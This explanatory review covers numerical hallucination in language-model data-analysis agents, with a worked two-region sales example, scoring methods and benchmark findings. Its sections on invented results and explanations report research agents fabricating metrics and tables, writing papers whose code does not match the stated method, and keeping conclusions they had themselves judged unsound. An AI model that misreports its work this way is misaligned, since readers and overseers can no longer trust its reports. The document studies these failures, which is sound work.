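# Numerical hallucination in data analysis by language models: causes, scoring and benchmark evidence

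## Data-analysis agents and what counts as a numerical hallucination

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting what comes next. Companies increasingly use them to answer questions about their own data. A manager types "how did sales change last quarter, and why?" and gets back a paragraph with totals, percentages and an explanation. Some of these numbers are wrong. The model may have added up the wrong column or given a growth rate without calculating it, and the wrong numbers look just like the right ones. Researchers call such errors numerical hallucinations, though they disagree about which errors count.

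### From question to answer

Data-analysis agents are language models that answer questions about data over several steps, usually with tools. A tool is a program that the model can run and whose output it can read, such as a database query or a Python script. *FDABench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines such an agent as a model, a set of tools and a policy for choosing among them based on the question and the results of earlier steps. The model coordinates the work without reading the whole dataset itself. It may also assign parts of the task to sub-agents, which are separate model runs that each handle one part and return the result. In one example from FDABench, a database sub-agent fetches figures from tables, others search the web and a document store, and a final model writes the report from what they return.

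Whatever its design, a data-analysis agent has to find the data, choose a calculation, carry it out and write up the result. Zhu, White and colleagues (*NumTrace*, 2026) built nearly the same stages (retrieve, extract, calculate, synthesize) into a pipeline for agents that read US company filings. They logged the output of every stage so they could see where a wrong number first appeared, which they note is not necessarily the stage that caused the error.

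Choosing the calculation is the easiest stage to overlook, because questions rarely specify which one to use. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*, describe a question about how the ratings of low-budget horror films relate to their budgets. The expected answer, a correlation of −0.1259, depends on taking "low-budget" to mean under $1 million, a threshold the question does not mention. A different cut-off gives a different correlation, even when the arithmetic is correct. The fact that a query runs without an error is also weak evidence that its answer is right. *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems* (2026) documents 153 failures across 236 analytical requests, although the queries ran. In one type of failure, the agent needed the official definition of a "reportable incident" but instead inferred a severity threshold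 from the data.

Researchers build benchmarks to measure how often agents get all this right. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of grading the answers. Grading usually starts from a reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct. A reference answer can be a single number, but it can also be more detailed. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Kolli, Chen and colleagues, 2026), business experts wrote reference answers that could specify the tables to use, the date window, the steps of the analysis and claims that the agent must not make.

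A rubric divides grading into criteria, each marked as met or not met. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on professional workbooks, has 3 to 30 criteria per task, about 11 on average. Often a second language model, known as a model judge, reads the answer and marks each criterion. Model judges also make mistakes, so benchmark builders check their marks against human judgments. *MBABench* (2026), a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks in finance, used 408 expert annotations for this check.

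### The two-region example

For example, a shop might sell in two regions, North and South. Its database stores only the number of orders and the average order value for each region in each quarter. The revenue column and the rows for the two regions combined are calculated from these figures.

| Quarter | Region | Orders | Average order | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | North | 100 | $50 | $5,000 |
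| Q1 | South | 300 | $20 | $6,000 |
| Q1 | Both | 400 | $27.50 | $11,000 |
| Q2 | North | 150 | $48 | $7,200 |
| Q2 | South | 200 | $22 | $4,400 |
| Q2 | Both | 350 | $33.14 | $11,600 |

Revenue rises by $600, or 5.5%. The average order value is total revenue divided by total orders, which gives $11,000 / 400 = $27.50 in the first quarter and $11,600 / 350 = $33.14 in the second. Averaging the two regional averages gives (50 + 20) / 2 = $35 and then (48 + 22) / 2 = $35. This is wrong because it gives North's 100 first-quarter orders the same weight as South's 300. An agent that made this mistake would report that the average order had not changed, when it had risen by about a fifth.

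### Contradicting a source and adding to it

Much of the vocabulary for hallucination comes from research on summarization. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted any part of a summary as a hallucination if the source document neither stated it nor allowed a reader to infer it. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresented material in the document, and extrinsic if it added material that was not there. In an intrinsic example from their study, a news summary garbled the article's names and titles and called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London. In an extrinsic one, a summary correctly dated the mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gave the year. They called correct additions like this factual hallucinations, and were willing to accept them when they improved the summary.

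In the two-region example, "South's revenue rose to $4,400" contradicts the data, because revenue fell to that figure from $6,000. "The shop spent $900 on advertising" adds a claim that doesn't follow from the data. The correct figure of $33.14 does neither. No cell in the database contains it, but it can be calculated from values that the database does contain.

The meanings of the two words have since changed. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "intrinsic" for anything inconsistent with the input, including unsupported additions, and "extrinsic" for output inconsistent with the model's training data. The invented advertising figure is therefore extrinsic in the 2020 sense and intrinsic in the 2025 sense. Bang and colleagues also separate hallucination from factuality, which they define as correctness about the world. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) keep this separation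 in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, noting that a statement can be true and still lack support in the context the model was supposed to use. The two ideas are closer in data analysis, because the data normally determine which answer is correct. In this setting, factuality means how far the claims in an answer are correct.

### Narrow and broad definitions

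Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) observe in *Benford's Curse* that there is no accepted definition of numerical hallucination. Some researchers use the term narrowly, for a number with no source. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) count a value in a financial summary as hallucinated when they cannot trace it to the input text. They distinguish numerical competence, calculating correctly on request, from numerical discipline, not stating amounts that the input doesn't support. *LAVA* (2026), a framework for auditing financial documents, likewise scores invented evidence separately from results that are only numerically wrong. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate business software, reserves "hallucination" for invented information asserted as truth and puts faulty logic and unchecked guesses in other categories.

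The broad use of "hallucination" covers any unsupported number. Shao and colleagues include miscounting and wrong copying alongside fabrication. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) blanks out numbers in the text of annual reports and has models restore them from the tables. It counts both misread cells and wrong growth rates as hallucinations. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026), by a data engineer at Cox Automotive, uses the broadest definition of the three. It includes wrong formulas, double counting, forgotten filters, unsupported explanations and queries that scan more data than they need. Such queries may be a nuisance, but calling them hallucinations makes the term too broad, because scanning extra data doesn't affect whether a number is right.

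Apart from such items, the broad use fits data analysis better. The narrow test is whether a number has a source, which has no clear answer for aggregates, single figures computed from many rows, and most numbers of interest are aggregates. The wrong $35, for example, was calculated from real cells. One of LAVA's own examples of invented evidence is a start date that the system had copied from the payment-date field of the same document, so the value had a source, but the wrong one. The narrow test can also miss most unsupported numbers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found that about four in five unsupported numbers in their sample of AI-written research papers existed in the agent's files but belonged to something else. Finally, a manager who reads that the average order stayed flat at $35 is equally misled however the figure was produced.

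The term "numerical hallucination" can cover invented numbers, misattributed numbers and bad calculations, as long as each is reported separately rather than combined into one error rate. Inventing a number and miscalculating one have different causes and need different fixes, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues object, with some justification, to commentary that treats all these errors as fabrication.

A numerical hallucination is a number or comparison of numbers stated as a finding that the data and the calculation do not support. The definition includes comparisons because a claim can be quantitative without containing a digit. "The average order held steady" is as false as "$35". Li and Liu have a category for such phrases, with "maintained stable debt levels" as an example.

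### What falls outside the definition

An omission is a failure of completeness, the extent to which an answer contains everything it should. If the agent reports only that revenue rose by 5.5%, its answer contains no unsupported number, but it leaves out that South lost more than a quarter of its revenue, which the manager would surely want to know. Kolli and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent was asked to compare first-quarter revenue with the year before. It gave headline figures within about 0.3% of the reference answer but skipped the required breakdown into number of projects and revenue per project. Zhu and colleagues track omissions separately by recording each requested figure as answered, missing or refused. A refusal can be the right answer if the filing does not report the figure.

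Rounding is also harmless within limits. Zhang and colleagues round the model's number and the correct one to the coarser precision of the two before comparing them. By that rule, "about 5%" is an acceptable report of the revenue growth, which is 5.4545% before rounding. "6%" matches a reference answer written as 5.5% but not the unrounded value, so a benchmark that stores rounded references will accept some answers that were rounded twice. Calculating with rounded figures is a subtler problem. An agent can report revenue as "$11,000, then about $12,000", but it should not use those two figures to calculate a rise of $1,000, or 9%.

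Some errors are already in the data. If a clerk had typed North's second-quarter average as $84 instead of $48, a faithful agent would report revenue of $17,000, which would be wrong about the shop because the table was wrong. Bang and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a document places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town and a model that must answer from the document replies "Paris", which is true but still counts as a hallucination. Similarly, an agent that quietly replaced $84 with $48 would report a number that its data do not support. It should flag the odd value and disclose any correction. Zhang and colleagues try to keep such conflicts out of their test by requiring that a report's text agree with its tables.

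### Hard cases

Suppose the agent correctly reports that revenue rose by $600, but reached the figure by multiplying the $2 rise in South's average order by South's 300 first-quarter orders. The method is invalid because it ignores North and the hundred orders that South lost. The definition requires both the data and the calculation to support the claim, and here only the data do, so this is a numerical hallucination, similar to the correct "2016" in the news summary. Only an inspection of the calculation can catch it, because the answer matches the reference. This is the most debatable of the rulings, since a manager who needs just the one figure has lost nothing, but the same method will almost certainly fail next quarter. An unusual method is not penalised if it is sound. For example, the agent could also reach $600 by adding up revenue region by region, or by multiplying total orders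 by the overall average order in each quarter and comparing the results.

A correct number with the wrong label is more clearly a numerical hallucination, even though the digits are genuine. For example, "North took $4,400 in the second quarter" gives South's figure as North's. Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. The model answered 256, a number that appears in the filing but was the holding of only one firm in the group. The group's total was 2,854,645. Older error schemes had trouble categorizing such mistakes. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020) has separate categories for incorrect numbers and incorrect names, and the error in "North took $4,400" could be either.

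Now suppose the agent forgets to filter by quarter. Asked for the second-quarter average order, it divides the revenue of both quarters by the orders of both quarters, $22,600 / 750, and reports $30.13. The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs include first-quarter rows. Zhu and colleagues put correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs in the same category as mislabelled numbers, while granting that such a claim is not always a mislabelled number in the ordinary sense. This one is, because $30.13 is the correct average for the half-year. The claim as written is a numerical hallucination, but changing either the label or the number would correct it.

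An estimate is not a hallucination if it is labelled as an estimate and follows from the data and a stated assumption. One example is "If revenue grows at the same rate again, the third quarter will bring in about $12,200", where a reader can see the assumption and reject it. Dutta and colleagues include questions that ask for projections, and they accept a direct answer that states its assumptions as one legitimate way to respond to a vague question. The same $12,200 reported as a third-quarter result would be a hallucination. So would "we estimate that advertising brought in 40% of the increase", because the database has no data on advertising and no calculation produced the figure.

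A checker sometimes cannot tell whether a number has support. Alfaqeeh and colleagues label a number "not found" rather than fabricated when no file the agent left behind supports it, because the agent may have computed the value without saving it.

### Precision and recall

Most scoring uses two ratios, precision and recall, which both count claims. A claim is one checkable statement in an answer. Precision is the share of stated claims that are correct, and it is the usual measure of factuality. Recall is the share of the claims an answer should contain that it states correctly, and it measures completeness.

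Suppose the reference answer to the manager's question contains six claims, and the agent's answer contains four.

| Claim in the reference answer | What the agent reported |
|---|---|
| Revenue rose by $600 | The same |
| That is a rise of 5.5% | The same |
| Orders fell from 400 to 350 | The same |
| The average order rose from $27.50 to $33.14 | The average order stayed at $35 |
| North's revenue rose by $2,200 | Nothing |
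| South's revenue fell by $1,600 | Nothing |

Three of the agent's four claims are correct, so precision is 3/4, or 75%. The answer contains three of the six expected claims, so recall is 3/6, or 50%. The wrong average lowers both ratios, while the missing regional figures lower only recall. An agent that answered "revenue rose by $600" and nothing else would score 100% on precision and 17% on recall, so neither ratio means much alone. Without a list of expected claims, recall has to be approximated. For long answers, Agnimo and colleagues follow HalluLens and compare the number of supported claims with a fixed quota of 32.

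Rubrics can set the same two requirements. GDP.xlsx has completeness criteria, which require every item of a set, and exclusivity criteria, which forbid any other item. The rubrics of 39 tasks contain both, so a passing answer to those tasks needs full recall and full precision on the set. If the six claims above were a rubric, the agent would meet half of the criteria. *GDP.pdf* (2026), a benchmark of questions about professional documents, reports the average share of criteria met but ranks models by the strict pass rate, which is the share of attempts that meet every criterion. The agent's answer would fail by that measure. An empty answer violates no prohibition, so a rubric made up only of prohibitions would pass it. Every rubric in GDP.xlsx therefore includes at least one criterion that requires content.

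## Errors in summaries, calculated figures and explanations

An answer to "how did sales change last quarter, and why?" usually mixes summaries of figures already in the data (such as South's 200 orders), figures the agent had to calculate (such as the average order across both regions), and explanations of the change. Each kind of statement has its own typical errors, because a summary depends mostly on reading the right cell, a calculated figure also depends on the choice of rows and formula, and an explanation depends on how several figures relate to each other.

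The older *Gold Standard Methodology* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) classifies errors by which words in the text are wrong. People marked the mistakes in computer-generated reports of basketball games using six categories: incorrect numbers, incorrect names, incorrect words, context errors, statements that nobody could check, and everything else. "South's revenue rose" contains an incorrect word. "South lost orders too" is a context error, because it is true of South but implies that North also lost orders. The scheme still works well for summaries but is less useful for calculated figures. The $35 average order and the $30.13 one would both count as incorrect numbers, although the first comes from a wrong formula and the second from a forgotten filter.

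### Summaries

The two-region example has room for all the common errors in summaries.

| Statement about the second quarter | Form of error | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| "South took $6,000" | Wrong cell | $4,400 ($6,000 was the first-quarter figure) |
| "North's share of revenue rose by 16.6%" | Wrong unit | 16.6 percentage points, from 45.5% to 62.1% |
| "South's revenue changed by $1,600" | Lost minus sign | −$1,600 |
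| "Orders went up" | Wrong direction | Down from 400 to 350 |
| "South is still the bigger region by revenue" | Wrong ranking | North leads, $7,200 to $4,400 |

One misread cell can cause several of these errors at once. An agent that misreads South's second-quarter revenue as $6,000 will also report that South held steady. Rankings also depend on the measure. South still has more orders than North, so "South is the bigger region" is true by orders and false by revenue.

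*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar errors in real cases. It tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about documents that 43 companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One model found the right two percentages for a company's revenue by geography, 70% and 65%, but swapped the years, which turned a fall into a rise. Another invented a company's current ratios (current assets divided by current liabilities) instead of calculating them from the balance sheet, and got the trend backwards. A third mixed up two companies and credited Cadiz, whose cash position had worsened, with the other company's improvement.

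The models were less accurate on comparisons than on single facts. Jiang and colleagues supplied the passages that each question needed, so wrong answers could not be due to failed searches. Average accuracy across the 17 models was 28.8% on questions about a single passage, 14.4% on questions that followed one company over several years, and 10.1% on questions that compared companies. The last two scores are 14.35 and 18.60 percentage points below the single-passage score, respectively. The paper's abstract assigns these drops to the opposite tasks, but its results table supports the order given here. Human experts scored 92%, 86% and 83% on the three types of question, so the questions were answerable.

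Hallucination accounts for only part of the drop. An answer had to be complete to count as correct, and some models often produced nothing usable. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave an empty or off-topic answer to 1,517 of the 2,500 company comparisons. Company comparisons also required reading an average of 5.6 passages and year comparisons 3, against one for the simplest questions. GPT-5 with web search showed no drop, scoring between 43% and 44% on all three tasks, although it was also one of the three model judges, which may have helped it. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and newer models have overtaken it, so the average drop probably reflects weak models more than current ones.

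A model can also copy a figure correctly but misinterpret it. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the 35 stocks in Spain's main index every month from April 2025 to January 2026. Some answers combined a company's debt in dollars with its market value in euros. Others treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign, although the scoring scheme counted it as a sign of a cheap stock, so a correct figure lowered the company's ranking. The study gives no error rates, and the models improved over the ten months, so it is weak evidence of how common these errors are.

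### Calculated figures

Much of the best documentation of calculation errors comes from *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 210 tasks. In 110 of them, agents design, build or modify data pipelines, the chains of queries that turn raw records into tables fit for analysis. The other 100 are open-ended business questions about databases that average about four tables and 85 columns. To answer each one, the agent explores the data with SQL (the standard language for querying databases) and Python, then writes a report.

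A model judge grades each report with a rubric of about 22 items, and accuracy carries two-thirds of the weight. Since a question may have several sound methods of answering it, the rubric has separate items for each method, and the judge applies the items for the one closest to the agent's. The rubric makes up 60% of the final score, and the other 40% comes from comparing the report's readability, depth and charts with those of five baseline reports.

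GPT-5 had the highest score on the business questions, 50.84 out of 100, although the paper's text and its checks on the judge give 56.14. It scored 64 for completeness and 44 for accuracy, so it carried out the required steps more often than it got them right. Its success rate was only 20% on tasks that modify an existing pipeline. Lei and colleagues attributed an average of 59% of the failures on the business questions to execution and calculation, 21% to planning and 20% to interpretation. The scores are for 2025 models, but the individual cases show mechanisms that do not depend on the model.

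**Wrong rows.** In one of these cases, an agent had to select records by education requirement. It filtered on the column with that name but never searched the job descriptions, which contained further matches. It therefore analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, omitting 23% of the sample, and all its later calculations used the wrong group of records. Lei and colleagues class this as a planning failure because the agent carried out its plan correctly.

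The shop could run into the same problem if it kept a list of individual orders and 40 of South's second-quarter orders were recorded under "Sth". A query for "South" would run without an error but find only 160 orders. At $22 each, they come to $3,520, which brings total revenue to $10,720. Revenue would then appear to have fallen by $280 when it had risen by $600.

**Double counting after a join.** A join combines two tables by matching their rows on shared columns. If a row in the first table has two matches in the second, it appears twice in the result. Suppose the agent joins the sales table to a list of regional managers, and North changed managers during the second quarter. North's $7,200 appears once for each manager, so total revenue comes out at $18,800 instead of $11,600, and growth at 71% instead of 5.5%.

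Lei and colleagues trace a similar error through a pipeline. An early table contained two rows for one account, both marked as current. A later join counted the account's spending twice, as 20,000 instead of 10,000. The final table showed company spending of 35,000 instead of 25,000 and an average per account of 17,500 instead of 12,500. The last query was correct, so an agent that checked only that query would have missed the error.

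**Wrong formula.** The simple average of the two regional order values is $35 in both quarters, but the overall order value rose by 20.5%. Averaging growth rates leads to the same mistake. North's revenue grew by 44% and South's shrank by 26.7%, which averages to a rise of 8.7%, but total revenue rose by only 5.5%.

An agent in DAComp made this error with unit prices. It calculated sales volume and revenue for each sales channel correctly, but then took a simple average of the prices instead of the weighted one the task needed, and drew misleading conclusions about which channels were profitable. It still earned five of the six points for that part of the rubric. Lei and colleagues call the correct method a "revenue-weighted average", presumably meaning revenue divided by units sold. Literally weighting the prices by revenue would also be wrong. For example, weighting the shop's first-quarter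 order values by revenue gives $33.64, while weighting them by the number of orders gives the correct $27.50.

Models can also get the arithmetic wrong when the formula is right. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk describe a model that gave a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct result was 0.56. In other cases, a model skipped the calculation and replaced missing earnings with zero, gave every bank the same default score of 0.85, or repeated an earlier final score with new workings.

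**Invented results.** Some reported figures have no calculation behind them. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on the same 100 scientific research tasks, from forming a hypothesis to writing the paper. A judge agent compared each paper with the code, data and logs from the run. It found invented metrics or tables in 3 of 100 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, 3 of 100 by Claude Sonnet 5 and 36 of 100 by Qwen3.7-Max.

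Other gaps between the paper and the work were far more common. In 72% of all runs, the code did not match the method described in the paper, and in 60.5% the judge could not trace a claim to anything the agent had run. Similarly, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that misattributed numbers in AI-written papers far outnumbered those with no source in the agent's files. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, about 15% of the failures the judge flagged were false alarms. That error is too small to explain the gap between 3 and 36, but it makes the exact counts somewhat uncertain.

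### Explanations

To explain why revenue rose by $600, an analyst can split the rise into a volume effect, due to changes in the number of orders, and a price effect, due to changes in what each order is worth. For each region:

- volume effect = (new orders − old orders) × old average order
- price effect = (new average order − old average order) × new orders

| Region | Volume effect | Price effect | Change in revenue |
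|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50 × $50 = $2,500 | −$2 × 150 = −$300 | $2,200 |
| South | −100 × $20 = −$2,000 | $2 × 200 = $400 | −$1,600 |
| Both | $500 | $100 | $600 |

The two effects always add up to the change in revenue, because the terms that mix old prices with new orders cancel. "Price" here loosely means the average order value recorded in the database, which can fall because prices fell or because customers bought fewer items per order.

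The split also depends on a convention. An analyst could equally value the change in orders at the new averages and apply the change in averages to the old orders. That gives a volume effect of $200 and a price effect of $400. Both versions are correct, so a careful agent states which one it used, and scoring against only one version will mark some sound explanations as wrong.

Even the correct $500 is easy to misdescribe. "We sold more, which added $500" is false, because total orders fell by 50. At the old overall average of $27.50, losing 50 orders costs $1,375. A larger share of the remaining orders came from North, where each order is worth more, and this adds $1,875, for a net gain of $500. The shift towards North is also the main reason the overall average order value rose by 20.5%, although the average fell by 4% in North and rose by only 10% in South.

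Explanations whose parts do not add up to the total change often mix the two conventions. "Higher volume added $500 and higher prices added $400" takes one figure from each convention and totals $900, although the rise was only $600. The opposite mixture, $200 and $100, leaves half of the rise unexplained. Both combinations are numerical hallucinations, even though each figure is valid under its own convention.

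The explanation "Revenue rose by $600 because North gained $2,200" gives two correct numbers but omits South's $1,600 loss, which lowers its recall but not its precision. For the manager, this may be the more harmful error, since South is the region that needs attention. The explanation would become false if the agent added that both regions did well or that South had no effect.

The third error is to give a cause that the data cannot show. The claim "A price cut in North brought in 50 extra orders" is unsupported, even though North's average order fell by $2 and its orders rose by 50. The database has no record of a price cut and doesn't show how many orders North would have received without one.

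Explanations seem to be harder for agents than descriptions. Lei and colleagues found that scores were much lower on questions about why something had happened than on questions about what had happened. The most detailed breakdown of faulty explanations comes from cloud computing, where engineers work out which component set off a burst of alerts. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models diagnose 300 faults in two software systems, using several workflows. GPT-5 then checked 3,073 of the diagnoses for 16 types of reasoning failure. Most of these types also apply to explanations of sales data.

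| Failure label | Equivalent in the two-region example |
|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | "Refunds in South doubled", when the database has no refunds |
| Confused provenance | Treating the higher overall average as the cause, when it is mostly a result of the shift to North |
| Spurious causal attribution | "North won customers from South", when the database does not identify customers |
| Evidential insufficiency | "South is in long-term decline", based on two quarters |
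| Arbitrary evidence selection | Citing North's gain and ignoring South's loss |
| Anchoring bias | Settling on prices as the cause without looking at orders |
| Failure to update belief | Repeating that orders rose after a query returned a fall |
| Internal contradiction | "Orders fell, and the extra orders lifted revenue" |
| Arithmetic or aggregation error | "$500 from volume and $400 from prices make $600" |

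The judge found an average of 4.6 to 5.1 types of failure per diagnosis, depending on how the model worked. The most widespread group was weakly supported claims about a particular cause: fabricated evidence, insufficient evidence, spurious causes and causes that came after their supposed effects. Arithmetic errors were rare for every model, whereas most failures in DAComp were in execution and calculation. The cloud models had little to calculate because they received ready-made alerts and could not run code.

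Some failures predicted a wrong diagnosis much better than others. The rate of correct diagnoses was at least 15 percentage points lower when a model anchored on one hypothesis, got stuck repeating itself, chose its evidence arbitrarily or ignored contrary evidence. These are correlations, and the scoring distorts some of them. Each model had to offer three hypotheses, and a diagnosis counted as correct if any of the three was right. Models often stretched the evidence to supply a second and third hypothesis, so confused provenance and insufficient evidence were associated with more correct diagnoses.

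Several of the six models date from 2024 and two have only 3 or 4 billion parameters, so the frequencies are a poor guide to current systems. The research agents that Fei and colleagues tested are much newer, but they still left contradictory evidence unaddressed in 61% of runs. According to the judge, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work but kept the conclusion in 82.5% of runs, though this is one of the labels Fei and colleagues trust less.

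One agent, for example, reported that a simple model for forecasting buildings' energy demand had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. The arithmetic was correct, but the neural network had barely trained and did little better than predicting the average every time. In its own review, the agent called the result "uninterpretable", but the abstract still opened with it.

### Which errors a reader can spot

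A manager who sees only the answer can check whether its figures agree with one another. How many errors this check catches depends on which figures the agent included.

| Error | Can a reader spot it from the answer alone? |
|---|---|
| Wrong cell | Only if it conflicts with another figure in the answer |
| Wrong sign, direction or ranking | Yes, if the answer gives both values |
| Missing or repeated rows | Rarely, unless the total is implausible |
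| Simple average of the order values | Only if the answer also gives total revenue and total orders |
| Invented number | Rarely |
| Parts that do not add up | Yes, if the answer gives every part and the total |
| Only North's gain | Yes, if it gives the total, since $2,200 is more than $600 |
| Cause that the data cannot show | Only if the reader knows what the database contains |

An average can also be checked against its inputs, because it cannot be lower than the smallest or higher than the largest. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk used this check to catch several errors in which a score that was supposed to be the average of two indicators lay outside the range between them. The shop's average order must be between $20 and $50 in the first quarter and between $22 and $48 in the second, so the false $35 passes the check in both quarters.

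Double counting can pass all of these checks. After the faulty join to the list of managers, the agent would report second-quarter revenue of $18,800, 500 orders and an average order of $37.60. The average is within the possible range, and $18,800 divided by 500 is $37.60. All three figures come from the same duplicated rows, so they are consistent with one another, and a reader would have to look at the query or count the rows to find the mistake.

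## Why models get numbers wrong without running code

A model that cannot run code receives the two-region table as plain text and has to produce "$11,600" the same way it produces any other word. Errors can occur when the digits are split up, when the model matches a figure to its headings, when it adds the figures, and when it writes out the result.

### How digits become tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, rather than as individual characters. A program called a tokenizer splits the text and gives each token an ID. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the neighbouring characters that occur together most often in a large body of text. This method suits words better than numbers because, as Ni (2026) explains in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, it splits numbers by how common their parts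 are and ignores place value. The number 12345 might be a single token, while 12346 becomes 123 and 46. The number 9.11 often ends in the token 11 and 9.9 in the token 9, which may be why some models have answered that 9.11 is larger.

Some developers avoid this by splitting every number into groups of up to three digits, as Meta did for Llama 3. The splits are more regular, but place value can still be unclear. If the tokenizer splits from the left, 11600 becomes 116 and 00, while 7200 becomes 720 and 0. The group 116 now stands for a larger amount than the group 720, and the model has to use the digits that follow to compare them correctly. Thousands separators help because 11,600 and 7,200 both split at the comma.

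The model then turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Ni cites evidence that the embeddings of successive integers are not arranged in order, but also studies that partly recovered a number's size from later stages of processing. Awkward tokens therefore make the task harder but not impossible. In Ni's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 could accurately compare much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 could, while Gemini was better at counting digits. Ni attributes the differences to the tokenizers, but the models also differ in size and training, so we can't tell from these tests whether the tokenizers are the cause.

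### From a cell to a sum

In the text version of the table, South's second-quarter row reads "Q2 | South | 200 | $22 | $4,400". The row doesn't label $4,400 as revenue, so the model has to connect it to the fifth heading, several lines above. It does this through attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on information from earlier ones. This is easy with six rows, but a company filing may contain twenty tables with similar headings. If the model makes a slightly wrong connection, it returns a real number from the wrong period or group.

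Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, have traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They looked for features, patterns of internal activity that they could link to a concept. The model did not add the units, carry the one and then add the tens. It used two paths in parallel:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" led to a feature for a sum near 92.
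- The other path worked out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A model's account of its arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it reached a number.

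The same 6-and-9 feature was active in other settings, including a table of rising costs and the publication years of journal articles. In one citation, volume 36 of a journal corresponded to 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, so the feature contributes to the result. The model can also compute an intermediate result without writing it out. To complete (4 + 5) × 3, it computed 9 and used it to reach 27.

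These traces cover short sums in one outdated model. Larger models may add differently, and adding a column of 40 figures is a different task from a single two-digit sum. Ni describes a related weakness in subtraction, where models often get the size of a negative answer right but omit the minus sign. An agent that subtracts South's $6,000 from $4,400 could report $1,600 instead of −$1,600.

A model using a correct method can still produce a wrong total because of the order in which it writes digits. People add long numbers from the right, but models write from the left, so they produce the leading digits before the ones that determine any carry. In $7,200 + $4,400 = $11,600, the hundreds do not carry. If South had taken $4,900, the hundreds would have carried and the total would have been $12,100, so a model that began with "11" would have been wrong.

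At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks either the most likely one or a random one weighted by those probabilities. The reader sees only the chosen token, so a total that was only slightly more probable than several alternatives looks the same as one that was almost certain.

Writing out intermediate steps reduces these problems, because each step is a smaller calculation and the model can refer back to earlier results. Ni tested Gemini 3 on basic number tasks with minimal and with extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 85.0% on numbers longer than the usual range. But on numbers of ordinary length, it fell from 92.5% to 86.4%, and each request used about 21 times as many tokens.

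### Why long tables are harder

A small error rate matters more as the number of steps grows. If each of 1,000 steps is right 99.9% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%. If the shop's database listed its 750 orders one by one, a model reading them at that rate would have a 47% chance of getting them all right. To get all 1,000 steps right 99% of the time, the model would need an error rate of at most about one in 100,000 steps.

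Real errors are not independent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models elementary tasks without tools, arranged in sets of four similar prompts, and measured how often a model answered all four prompts correctly on four attempts each. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 attempts right about 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time because its errors were concentrated in a few prompts that it failed repeatedly. If steps within a long calculation behave similarly, the 37% figure is too pessimistic for most tables, but running the same question again will often reproduce the same mistake.

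The *Oolong* benchmark (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on length. One half joins many short texts, such as news headlines or text messages, into a long document with a date and a user ID for each text. Questions ask which category of text is most common, how many texts in a category a given user wrote, or whether a category became more frequent after a certain date. Each text is easy to classify, but the answer depends on nearly all of them. The other half uses transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show and requires counts of dice rolls and spells, which fans had already tallied by hand.

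Answers in words or dates have to match exactly. A numerical answer scores 0.75 raised to the power of its absolute error, so a count that is off by one scores 0.75 and one that is off by ten scores about 0.06. The scores below are for the first half of the benchmark, out of 100.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
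| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

Models had more trouble finding and counting the relevant entries than classifying them. A document of 128,000 tokens holds well over a thousand headlines, so accumulated misclassifications could have explained the decline in scores on longer documents. Bertsch and colleagues tested this by giving four models the correct category beside every text. Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer documents. Anyone who pastes a long sales table into a chat window can therefore expect similar trouble, even though its rows are already labelled.

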